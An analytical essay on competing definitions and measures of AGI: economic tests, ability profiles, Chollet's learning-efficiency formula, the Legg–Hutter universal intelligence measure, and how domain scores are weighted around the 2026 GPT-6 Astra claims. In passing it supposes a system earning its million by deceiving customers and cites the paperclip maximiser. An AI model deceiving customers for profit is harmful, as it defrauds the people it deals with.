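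Each step of that selection excludes something. Farming falls below the 5% cut. Total pay is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so a small or badly paid occupation drops out however much skill it takes. Looking after one's own children or parents isn't counted in GDP. The selection also depends on prices. If machines became so good at translation that translators' pay collapsed, a later edition built by the same rules would have less reason to include translators, even though the machines would be no worse at translating. GDPval's designers were open about their rules, which are useful for finding out which system could do more of America's paid office work but less suitable for finding out which is more intelligent. As Aguilera Briones argues, economic value is not a cognitive property, and a machine may displace a worker simply because it is cheap.

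Mustafa Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million replaces all these occupations with a single result. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted to test what a machine could do in the world, not just what it could say. Making that much money would take research, planning, negotiation and persistence, and the bank balance is easy to check. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, mentions a real case in which an AI ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

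Losses like these are some evidence of a system's judgement. But profit is a poor unit for comparing systems because it also depends on luck, the season and who else is selling. A hundred copies of the same capable system would ruin one another's profits if they all tried to sell the same gadget. A system that makes its million by deceiving customers would also pass the test, unless a rule forbids it.

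### A profile of human abilities

Psychologists usually test people with short tasks rather than whole jobs. The tasks are meant to isolate memory, reasoning or perception, and psychologists report a score for each. Burnell and colleagues apply this approach to AI with their ten faculties. So does a 2025 proposal with thirty-three authors, which defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on decades of test results.

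Using an existing theory has an advantage. Aguilera Briones observes that because psychologists settled the list of domains beforehand, nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a favoured model do badly at it. A profile also shows where a system is weak. In the proposal's evaluation, the models of 2025 were strong on tasks that depended on knowledge and very poor at storing long-term memories. A count of completed tasks could easily have hidden this pattern.

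A profile of abilities favours systems that resemble a human mind, which an employer may not care about. For example, OpenAI describes an experimental feature of Codex, its coding tool, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes through a long piece of work and search earlier messages for anything the notes left out. An employer would be satisfied if the model found last week's test results this way, but someone compiling a profile has to decide whether it counts as memory. If system A has better notes and search, and system B retains more without them, the employer and the profiler may rank the two in opposite orders.

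A human profile also leaves out abilities that people lack. Under a definition that requires only that a system match an educated adult, a system that could consider ten thousand patients' records at once would get no extra credit for it. The tests have worked well with people, but that doesn't guarantee that they measure the same abilities in a machine.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, a software engineer who later co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, rejected performance as the unit altogether in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His reason was that developers can buy skill. With enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, a program can become excellent at chess without being able to learn anything else. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

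skill × difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

where the difficulty of generalisation reflects how far the task departs from what the system has already met, priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the practice it needed. The full formula weights the tasks and averages over them.

Suppose system A reaches a skill of 0.9 at an unfamiliar game after 10,000 practice rounds, while system B reaches 0.6 after 100. A ranks first on performance. But if the game is equally new to both and we leave out priors for simplicity, B gains about 67 times as much skill per round (0.6/100, or 0.006, against 0.9/10,000, or 0.00009). Chollet measures priors and experience in bits of information rather than rounds, but the ranking reverses in the same way. A company that files tax returns would want A, while someone designing a household robot, which has to work in a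 different kitchen in every house, might well prefer B.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, and companies seldom disclose everything they trained a model on. Chollet's ARC benchmarks work around these problems by using puzzles that people find easy, that need little specialised knowledge and that a system should not have seen before. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the system gets no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it has to explore its surroundings, build a model of how they work, identify the goal and plan how to reach it.

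Critics reply that a high score may show a talent for this type of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and ordinary people can solve them, so a machine that fails is missing something real. That is a good argument about systems that fail, but it's much weaker about systems that pass, since they might still lack abilities the puzzles don't test. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but not many other aspects of AGI.

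The unit gives more weight to adaptability than to accumulated knowledge. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, goes further. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and still learn and reason much better. A patient choosing a doctor, however, might prefer the one who had read everything.

### Bodies, mechanisms and groups

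Whether to include physical tasks is one choice that arises whichever unit a standard uses. According to Scientific American, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky included a physical task in 1970 when he predicted machines that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that most people in the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind the rest of computing.

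It is reasonable to leave out physical tasks on the grounds that a paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to make coffee. Leaving them out because machines are poor at them produces the same task list, but that reason comes close to the predetermined conclusions that Anderson objected to. The choice also affects the ranking, since a language model that writes excellent reports and a robot that can cook and clean would swap places depending on whether housework counted.

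Standards also differ over whether to judge outcomes or the processes behind them. Morris and colleagues judge what a system can do, which lets outsiders test a model whose workings its owner keeps secret. The argument for judging processes is that two systems may give the same correct answer when one has worked it out and the other has memorised it. The Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001, combines the two approaches. A machine passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The verdict therefore depends partly on how well the designers understand the machine, and a machine could lose its pass if their understanding improved.

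A standard based on a system's internal organisation favours some research programmes over others. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's conditions could exclude a system that beat every rival on every task. Chollet's position is less restrictive, because he asks how much a system knew and practised beforehand but doesn't prescribe how it must work.

It is also unclear what counts as one system. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", and in 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general capability might come from a large collection of specialised services rather than a single agent. Hardly anyone could do half of all human jobs, so a definition based on "most work" compares the machine with a society rather than a person. An employer choosing between a single model and a hundred specialised ones may not care how many there are. But the number matters to someone who wants to know whether AI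 can transfer what it learns in one field to another, because a hundred specialised models can cover every field without transferring anything.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (The Next Web, 2026). It was his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again, again* reports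 that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

Neither man named a definition or a test, so AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, starting with Turing's.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The evidence is strong for the imitation game, which is Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A machine had therefore passed the oldest test on the list well before Astra, but few people concluded that AGI had arrived.

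Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, still declined to call Astra AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Astra's results on work tasks were mixed. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks), and 41.4% on AutomationBench (tasks resembling office procedures). These scores don't measure the share of economically valuable work Astra can do or the share of jobs in which it outperforms people, so they don't settle whether it meets the charter's definition. Reliability also matters, because the charter requires a high degree of autonomy. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about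 12 hours on tasks where it succeeded half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed four times in five.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Huang with a harder test. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet on ten tasks, agreeing that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. At least one task was closer to being achieved than this suggests. This task requires a system to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had done this for a solution to the Navier–Stokes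 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. To complete the task, however, a system must be able to do the same for any proof a judge might pick.

A stronger internal model produced the solution, and AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems achieved together. Someone who counts OpenAI's systems as a group could credit the group with both the solution and the checking.

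*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, argues that Marcus set the standard too high because several of his tasks describe superintelligence, and that critics of the companies keep changing their criteria. The complaint has some force, since very few people will ever write a prize-winning book or make a Nobel-worthy discovery, let alone both. But it doesn't support Huang, who hadn't set any criteria.

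Other old tests had no direct result. The society lists evaluations of Astra in areas from reasoning and web browsing to cybersecurity and professional work. None of them has the model make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or enrol at a university, so Wozniak's coffee test and Goertzel's student test remain open. Goertzel, who had tried Astra himself, told Musser that it only did things he could do on his own, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The extra speed might be enough for Astra to outperform him under an economic definition, but it would matter very little under one that counts originality.

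### One claim under five definitions

Aguilera Briones did a similar comparison in June 2026, but applied the definitions to a single argument instead of a single model. The argument, a composite of views common between 2023 and 2025, is that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones assessed it under five families of definition, counting the Levels of AGI grid as its own family.

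Only the definitions based on task performance could confirm a claim of general intelligence, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The result under the economic definitions was undetermined, because nobody had shown that AI could replace labour on a broad scale. The rating on DeepMind's grid was "Emerging". The ability-profile definition was not met, because long-term memory was weak. The learning-efficiency definitions were not met either, since the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had solved only 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

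All of that evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, so it does not show whether current models meet the definitions. The ARC result in particular is out of date. Even so, Astra's scores did not qualify it as AGI, because failing ARC Prize's puzzles could rule a system out, but ARC Prize had never offered passing them as sufficient proof. The exercise is also limited, as its author acknowledges, because one person chose the definitions, reconstructed the claim and did the scoring.

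Aguilera Briones's most useful finding is that the phrase "a well-educated adult" can set two different standards. Someone who says that AI outperforms such an adult on many tasks may have in mind essays, code and exam questions. The psychometric proposal requires a system to match that adult in every domain, including memory. The popular claim sounds as if AI meets this stricter standard, when it meets only the easier one. A defender of the claim could reply that matching human memory is an unreasonable requirement for a machine that already does most of what educated people get paid for. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another and thinks proponents should make that argument openly.

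In the same month, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offered a more sympathetic explanation of the disagreement. He argued that definitions of AGI now diverge because systems have come close to the target, and that this doesn't show the idea was always empty. Similarly, a driver going from Edinburgh to London doesn't need to know exactly where London begins until near the end of the journey, but London is a real destination throughout. History supports his argument, since every definition discussed here would have ruled out the best programs of 2015, which could master Go or a set of Atari games.

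Huxiu drew the opposite conclusion from the same disagreement, arguing that its persistence proves AGI has not arrived, because the arguments would have stopped if a system had crossed the threshold. This would follow if everyone had the same threshold in mind, but Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with open-ended language, while Bach is waiting for a system trained on less text than he has read. The arguments might stop once a single system satisfied both of them, satisfied Marcus, and passed the coffee-making test. Until then, people who define AGI differently will keep disagreeing even when they accept the same test results.

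## The attempt to average over every possible task

One way to end a dispute about which tasks matter is to include all of them. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then made the range as wide as they could. In their view, the mix of puzzles in an ordinary intelligence test reflects the culture and values of the people who wrote it, but computation is not tied to any particular culture. Theorists still use their measure, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a formal definition of machine intelligence.

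### The formula

Legg and Hutter treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when somebody tosses two coins, and a correct guess earns a reward. An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the score of the agent π, which can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons.
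- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

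The formula needs weights because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If intelligent agents favor simple hypotheses, a test should reward them for doing so on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

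The cap on total reward also affects how the measure weighs early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter accept that which agent is better depends on how we value early and late rewards. Capping the total lets them avoid setting a discount rate for future rewards, since each environment then determines when its rewards arrive. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that postponing a large part of a capped reward generally takes a longer program. The heavily weighted environments therefore tend to give rewards early, which creates an unintended bias towards agents that do well quickly.

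### Two environments and two machines

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that describes chess can be a few bits long in a language with a built-in command for the game, but has to include the rules in a language without one. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2, and agent B does the reverse. On machine U the environments have complexities of 2 and 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A therefore scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231. On machine W the complexities are 5 and 2.

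| Reference machine | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| W | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.078 | 0.231 |

These numbers are invented, and the real sum has infinitely many terms, but the example shows how changing the machine can reverse a ranking even though neither agent's behavior changes.

A theorem limits how much the choice of machine affects K. Each machine can imitate the other, so switching between them changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translation program. A few bits are negligible for a large file, but here three bits change a weight by a factor of eight, and simple environments dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight.

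Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change agents' relative intelligence. Yet they list objectivity among the measure's merits and say it doesn't depend on subjective criteria. That is hard to reconcile with their admission unless the choice of machine is itself objective.

### How far the machine can move a score

Hutter later helped to show how serious the problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied a version of the measure that discounts later rewards and keeps every score between 0 and 1. They applied it to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which earns the highest possible score on the machine that defines it but which no real computer could run. They proved two results that hold for any margin ε, however small:

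- For any AIXI, there is another choice of machine on which it scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any policy that a computer can follow, there is a choice of machine on which that policy scores within ε of the best possible score. The policy can be to do nothing.

The proof of the result about AIXI uses an environment designed to punish its first action. An agent that takes that action receives a reward of 0 forever ("hell"), and an agent that takes any other receives 1 forever ("heaven"). This environment gets a weight of 1 − ε, and the remaining ε is shared among all environments in their old proportions. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new weighting is as universal as the old one. AIXI now earns almost no reward, while any agent that takes a different first action earns almost the maximum. The same construction would work against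 any agent whose first action is known.

The proof for the do-nothing policy uses a "dogmatic prior", which gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy but gives it zero reward forever if it ever departs from that policy. Even the best agent then has reason to conform until the policy's expected future reward becomes very low. Because the measure discounts later rewards, and the best agent imitates the idle one for long enough, the two get nearly the same score.

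In a further theorem, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, meaning that none does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Wherever two agents first act differently, we can pick either one and find an environment that leads both to that point and then rewards only that agent forever. System A might beat system B on all ten tests in a short list, which would settle their order on that list for any choice of weights. But A can't beat B on every task, so once every task is included, their order can depend on the weights.

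### What a natural machine would have to be

These proofs show that bad reference machines exist, but a defender can reply that nobody would choose one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity, and they expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested the idea by generating environments from random programs run on a simple machine called BF. The test gave sensible results, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. This is mildly encouraging because BF was the first machine they tried, but they acknowledged that it was only one data point.

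The word "simple" brings back the original difficulty, because the length of a machine's description also depends on the language used to describe it. Leike and Hutter consider accepting only machines that are easy to translate to and from an agreed machine, but they concede that somebody would still have to choose the agreed machine. A loose limit on translation also wouldn't exclude the rigged machine. If their dogmatic prior is set so that the best agent abandons the policy only when its expected reward falls to 0.001, the rigged machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

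Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid choosing a single machine by averaging over all of them. To give less weight to machines that are hard for others to imitate, he imagined universal computers randomly imitating one another and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each. He proved that no stable set of shares exists for the full set of computers. Restricting the set can help, but then someone has to choose the restriction.

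Another candidate is the universe itself. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical machine that could compute it. It also reports that Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction underlies Legg and Hutter's weights, had found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was desirable. Subjectivity makes sense for a forecaster, who should use what she already knows, but it's awkward for a shared standard because people with different knowledge or assumptions would build different ones.

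*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for writing programs, and that people may find it easier to recognise a natural code than a natural machine. Choosing a natural code or machine would keep the score neutral only if "natural" could be defined without presupposing a reference machine, and if the definition selected one machine or a group of machines that rank agents in the same order. "Natural" could mean that short programs describe the situations agents actually meet. That would be a factual matter, but the score would then measure success in our world rather than in every possible one. If it means that short programs describe the tasks we care about, the score again depends on a choice of goals.

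According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. The theorem on dominance suggests that if we applied this rule to universal intelligence, we could not rank any two agents that behave differently.

### The anytime test

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a more practical version. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate. They replace K with a computable quantity, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts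 at random should average 0.

The test begins with the simplest environments and allows a microsecond for each. After each one, it multiplies the difficulty level by 1 + *r*/2, where *r* is the agent's average reward. At level 8, an average of 0.5 raises the agent to level 10, and −0.5 lowers it to level 6. The time allowed grows by half each round, so slow agents eventually get a chance to act. No environment appears twice, and the final score is the average reward over all the environments used.

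Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also exclude any environment in which the agent's actions could stop affecting its rewards. They did this for efficiency, since such an environment can't distinguish good agents from bad ones once the rewards are fixed. The rule also excludes the heavens and hells in Leike and Hutter's proofs. But a fatal mistake also leaves an agent unable to affect its rewards, so the test can't measure whether a system avoids one, and somebody choosing a surgical robot might care about that most. Speed also counts for more in a shorter test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer a version that ignores speed, so examiners have to decide whether speed is part of intelligence. Both versions still require a choice of reference machine.

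Random programs would almost never generate an environment with other intelligent beings in it, so the basic test measures little of a system's social ability. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest adding other agents by hand. Their anYnt project later proposed a "Darwin-Wallace distribution" as a more realistic source of environments. Its realism is a good reason to prefer it, but using it moves the test away from the original aim of favouring no particular world.

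An early trial also raised doubts about what the test measures. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave versions of a prototype universal test to people and to Q-learning, a fairly simple learning program. Q-learning scored competitively with people, even though it could do very little outside such exercises. Perhaps the tasks were too simple to bring out what people do well.

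### Success at whatever earns a reward

The formula also assumes that intelligence is success at obtaining whatever reward an environment offers, and changing the machine would not affect this assumption. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it the instrumentality thesis. Under this thesis, intelligence is a means to an agent's ends, and judging which ends are worthwhile is a separate matter. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to fill the world with paperclips. On the instrumental view, it could be extremely intelligent even though its goal is not worthwhile.

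They object that working out which goals are worth pursuing could be a form of intelligence. An assistant with this ability might refuse a pointless or harmful task. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, it would lose points for refusing in every environment that rewards obedience.

The formula also includes environments that reward wise refusals, but it includes others that reward foolish ones, and it weights them by the length of their programs, not by whether the refusal was wise. The agent couldn't set its own rewards either. Legg and Hutter say this would make their framework meaningless, because a perfect agent would award itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs.

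Leike and Hutter mention an agent that reveals the same assumption. AIXI's "twin sister" understands every environment as well as AIXI does but always seeks the lowest reward, so it gets the lowest possible score despite needing just as much skill. The formula therefore measures ability combined with pursuit of the reward on offer. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find useful machines, and Legg and Hutter say they want to build powerful and flexible ones. The formula favours no particular goal, but it does assume an answer to whether judging goals is part of intelligence.

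### Convention or value judgement

Choosing a reference machine need not involve a value judgement. Someone could choose BF because it is small, or pick a machine at random, without any opinion about which tasks are worth doing. The choice is then an arbitrary convention, and critics who say that every choice in a standard expresses a goal are wrong about this one. It becomes a value judgement if someone defends the machine by arguing that it gives more weight to important tasks.

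But this concession is not enough to defend neutrality, because changing the reference machine can put B ahead of A, whereas switching from inches to centimetres never changes which of two tables is longer. A buyer, a regulator or a rival laboratory could reasonably ask why this machine should decide the ranking. It would be honest to answer that some machine had to be chosen, but that would give them no reason to rely on the result.

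Alexandrova's advice to give reasons and consult the people affected suits a value judgement, but there is little to discuss about an arbitrary convention. Testers can still choose the machine in advance and repeat the comparison on others. If system A beats system B on all of them, the choice among those machines doesn't affect the order. If the order changes, "A is more intelligent than B" is incomplete without the name of the machine, just as a Rockwell hardness number is incomplete without its scale.

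## How domain scores are weighted and combined

Legg and Hutter had to weight infinitely many environments. A standard built from a profile of human abilities has only a handful of domains, so its designers can list all the weights in a short table. Anyone can then vary the weights, or the rule that combines the scores, and see how much the total changes.

### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, is a convenient example because it gives a score for every domain. Each of its ten domains is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, and they expect people to grade systems by hand and to disagree a little. Their own grades for two OpenAI models were as follows.

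| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still had no scores for newer ones, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, relied on the published table. The scores don't show what current systems can do, but they are enough to show how the arithmetic works.

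Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth", and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are appealing because they seem to favour nobody when people disagree about which abilities matter most.

The effect of equal weighting depends on what counts as one ability. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who co-wrote the AGI definition, once listed sixteen broad human abilities, with a single entry for storing and retrieving long-term memories. The definition splits that entry into two domains, so long-term memory makes up 20% of the total. If we merge the two, average their scores and weight the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 gets 61% instead of 57%.

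The weights inside the domains aren't equal either. Recognising speech is worth 4 points and keeping a musical beat is worth 1. Planning a sequence of actions is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. If every ability within a domain counted equally, GPT-5's score for auditory processing would fall from 60% to 33% of the maximum, and its total would fall to 53%. Someone who believes in equal weights could therefore defend a total of 53%, 57% or 61%, depending on the level at which they apply them.

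### Weighting abilities by importance

Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that "equal weighting isn't neutral", since it amounts to a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. Under equal weights, a system loses as much by having no memory storage as by having no speed, even though a slow system can still learn from its experience and one that retains nothing can't.

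Reynolds proposes weighting each domain by its causal centrality, meaning how much the other abilities depend on it. He can't measure this directly, so he estimates it. Between 60% and 90% of the estimate comes from human test results, which show how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor, *g*. The rest comes from judgements about which abilities support which. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed.

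With these weights, GPT-5 scores about 64% and GPT-4 about 30%. Reynolds's main complaint was that equal weights are too lenient towards systems without memory storage, but his own weights are even more lenient because they reduce the weight of storage from 10% to 7%.

Part of the explanation may be that Reynolds relies on correlations with *g*, which describe how people differ from one another. Nearly every healthy adult can store new memories, so comparing them reveals little about what would happen to a mind that could store none. He acknowledges that correlations are a poor substitute for experiments and hopes that laboratories will eventually run the experiments on AI systems, by impairing one ability and seeing which others suffer.

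Such experiments could determine the weights, but only for people who want to weight each ability by how much other abilities depend on it. A company that needs a system to transcribe meetings has no reason to give hearing a low weight just because few other abilities depend on it.

Suppose we adopt no theory of how to weight the domains and require only that each count for between 5% and 15% of the total. GPT-5 can then score anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4 anywhere from 15.5% to 38.5%. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5 scores higher even with the least favorable weights for it and the most favorable for GPT-4. But people who choose different weights could disagree about whether GPT-5 scores above 50%.

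### From the average to the weakest link

Every weighted average is compensatory, which means that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks this is the wrong kind of rule for general intelligence, whatever the weights. He replaces the average with a power mean. If a system's scores in *n* domains are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, its total is

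((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much high scores in some domains can offset low scores in others. At *p* = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further, it approaches the lowest score. If there were only two domains, a system scoring 90 in one and 10 in the other would get 50 from the average, 30 from the geometric mean, 18 from the harmonic mean and 10 if only the lowest score counted.

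In Fourati's calculation, GPT-5 scores 58% with an exponent of *p* = 1, one percentage point more than in the table above. It scores 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and 0% at *p* = −0.5 and below. To avoid picking one exponent, he averages the score over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so its result should be 0. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. His result corresponds to setting this floor at one millionth of full marks. A floor a thousand times smaller would give about 8%, and a floor of 1% of full marks would give about 39%. Nobody has measured which floor is right, and the choice affects the result more than GPT-5's score in any of the other nine domains.

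The averaged score is steadier but still depends on how the zero is handled. By my simplest calculation, keeping the zero lowers the score from 24% to about 22%, while setting a floor of 1% raises it to about 36%.

Fourati argues for a stricter rule on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. In people, for instance, poor working memory can hold back reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. That comparison fits Fourati's rule better than their own method of summing scores. But if a lack of memory storage had held back GPT-5's mathematics, its mathematics score should already show it, and GPT-5 got full marks. Fourati could answer that short tests don't reveal the damage. Models often make up for missing storage by keeping a lot of text in working memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this fails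 on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier edition of the ARC puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because the scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and an easier set could have matched the 58% just as well.

The choice of rule also affects which improvements count as progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. The average rises from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean, calculated with his floor, rises from 16% to about 55%.

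### What survives a change of rule

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and the same in the other three, so moving weight between domains can shrink or erase its lead but can't put GPT-4 ahead. Fourati's rules can't do so either, because none of them lowers a total when a score goes up. GPT-5 also matches or beats GPT-4 on every ability within the domains, so changing the weights at that level can't reverse the order. The only way to reverse it is to give some ability a negative weight, which someone might do if they considered that ability dangerous.

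People with different goals can also agree on which systems score 100%. A system with full marks in every domain gets 100% under any weights and any value of *p*, and a system that falls short in any domain with a positive weight gets less. If AGI means 100%, whether a system qualifies doesn't depend on the weights or *p*, but with a threshold of 90% it would. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a system that scores 90% overall and 0% for memory storage, and say that it would suffer from a form of amnesia.

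The two scoring methods also give different pictures of how much progress remains. On the simple sum, GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 and had 43 left, about one and a half times that gain. On Fourati's averaged score, it gained 17 points and had 76 left, about four and a half times that gain. Drawing a straight line through the two models' scores would therefore give very different dates for AGI from the same test results, though two points are too few to justify such a forecast.

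Dominance is also less common than this example suggests. If a coin toss decided which of two systems led in each domain, one of them would lead in all ten only once in 512 times. An invented system X, with scores of 6, 7, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 in the order of the table, has no outstanding strength and no serious weakness. Its total is 56%, one point behind GPT-5.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | System X |
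|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27 | 57 | 56 |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30 | 64 | 56 |
| Memory storage 20%, the rest equal | 24 | 51 | 56 |
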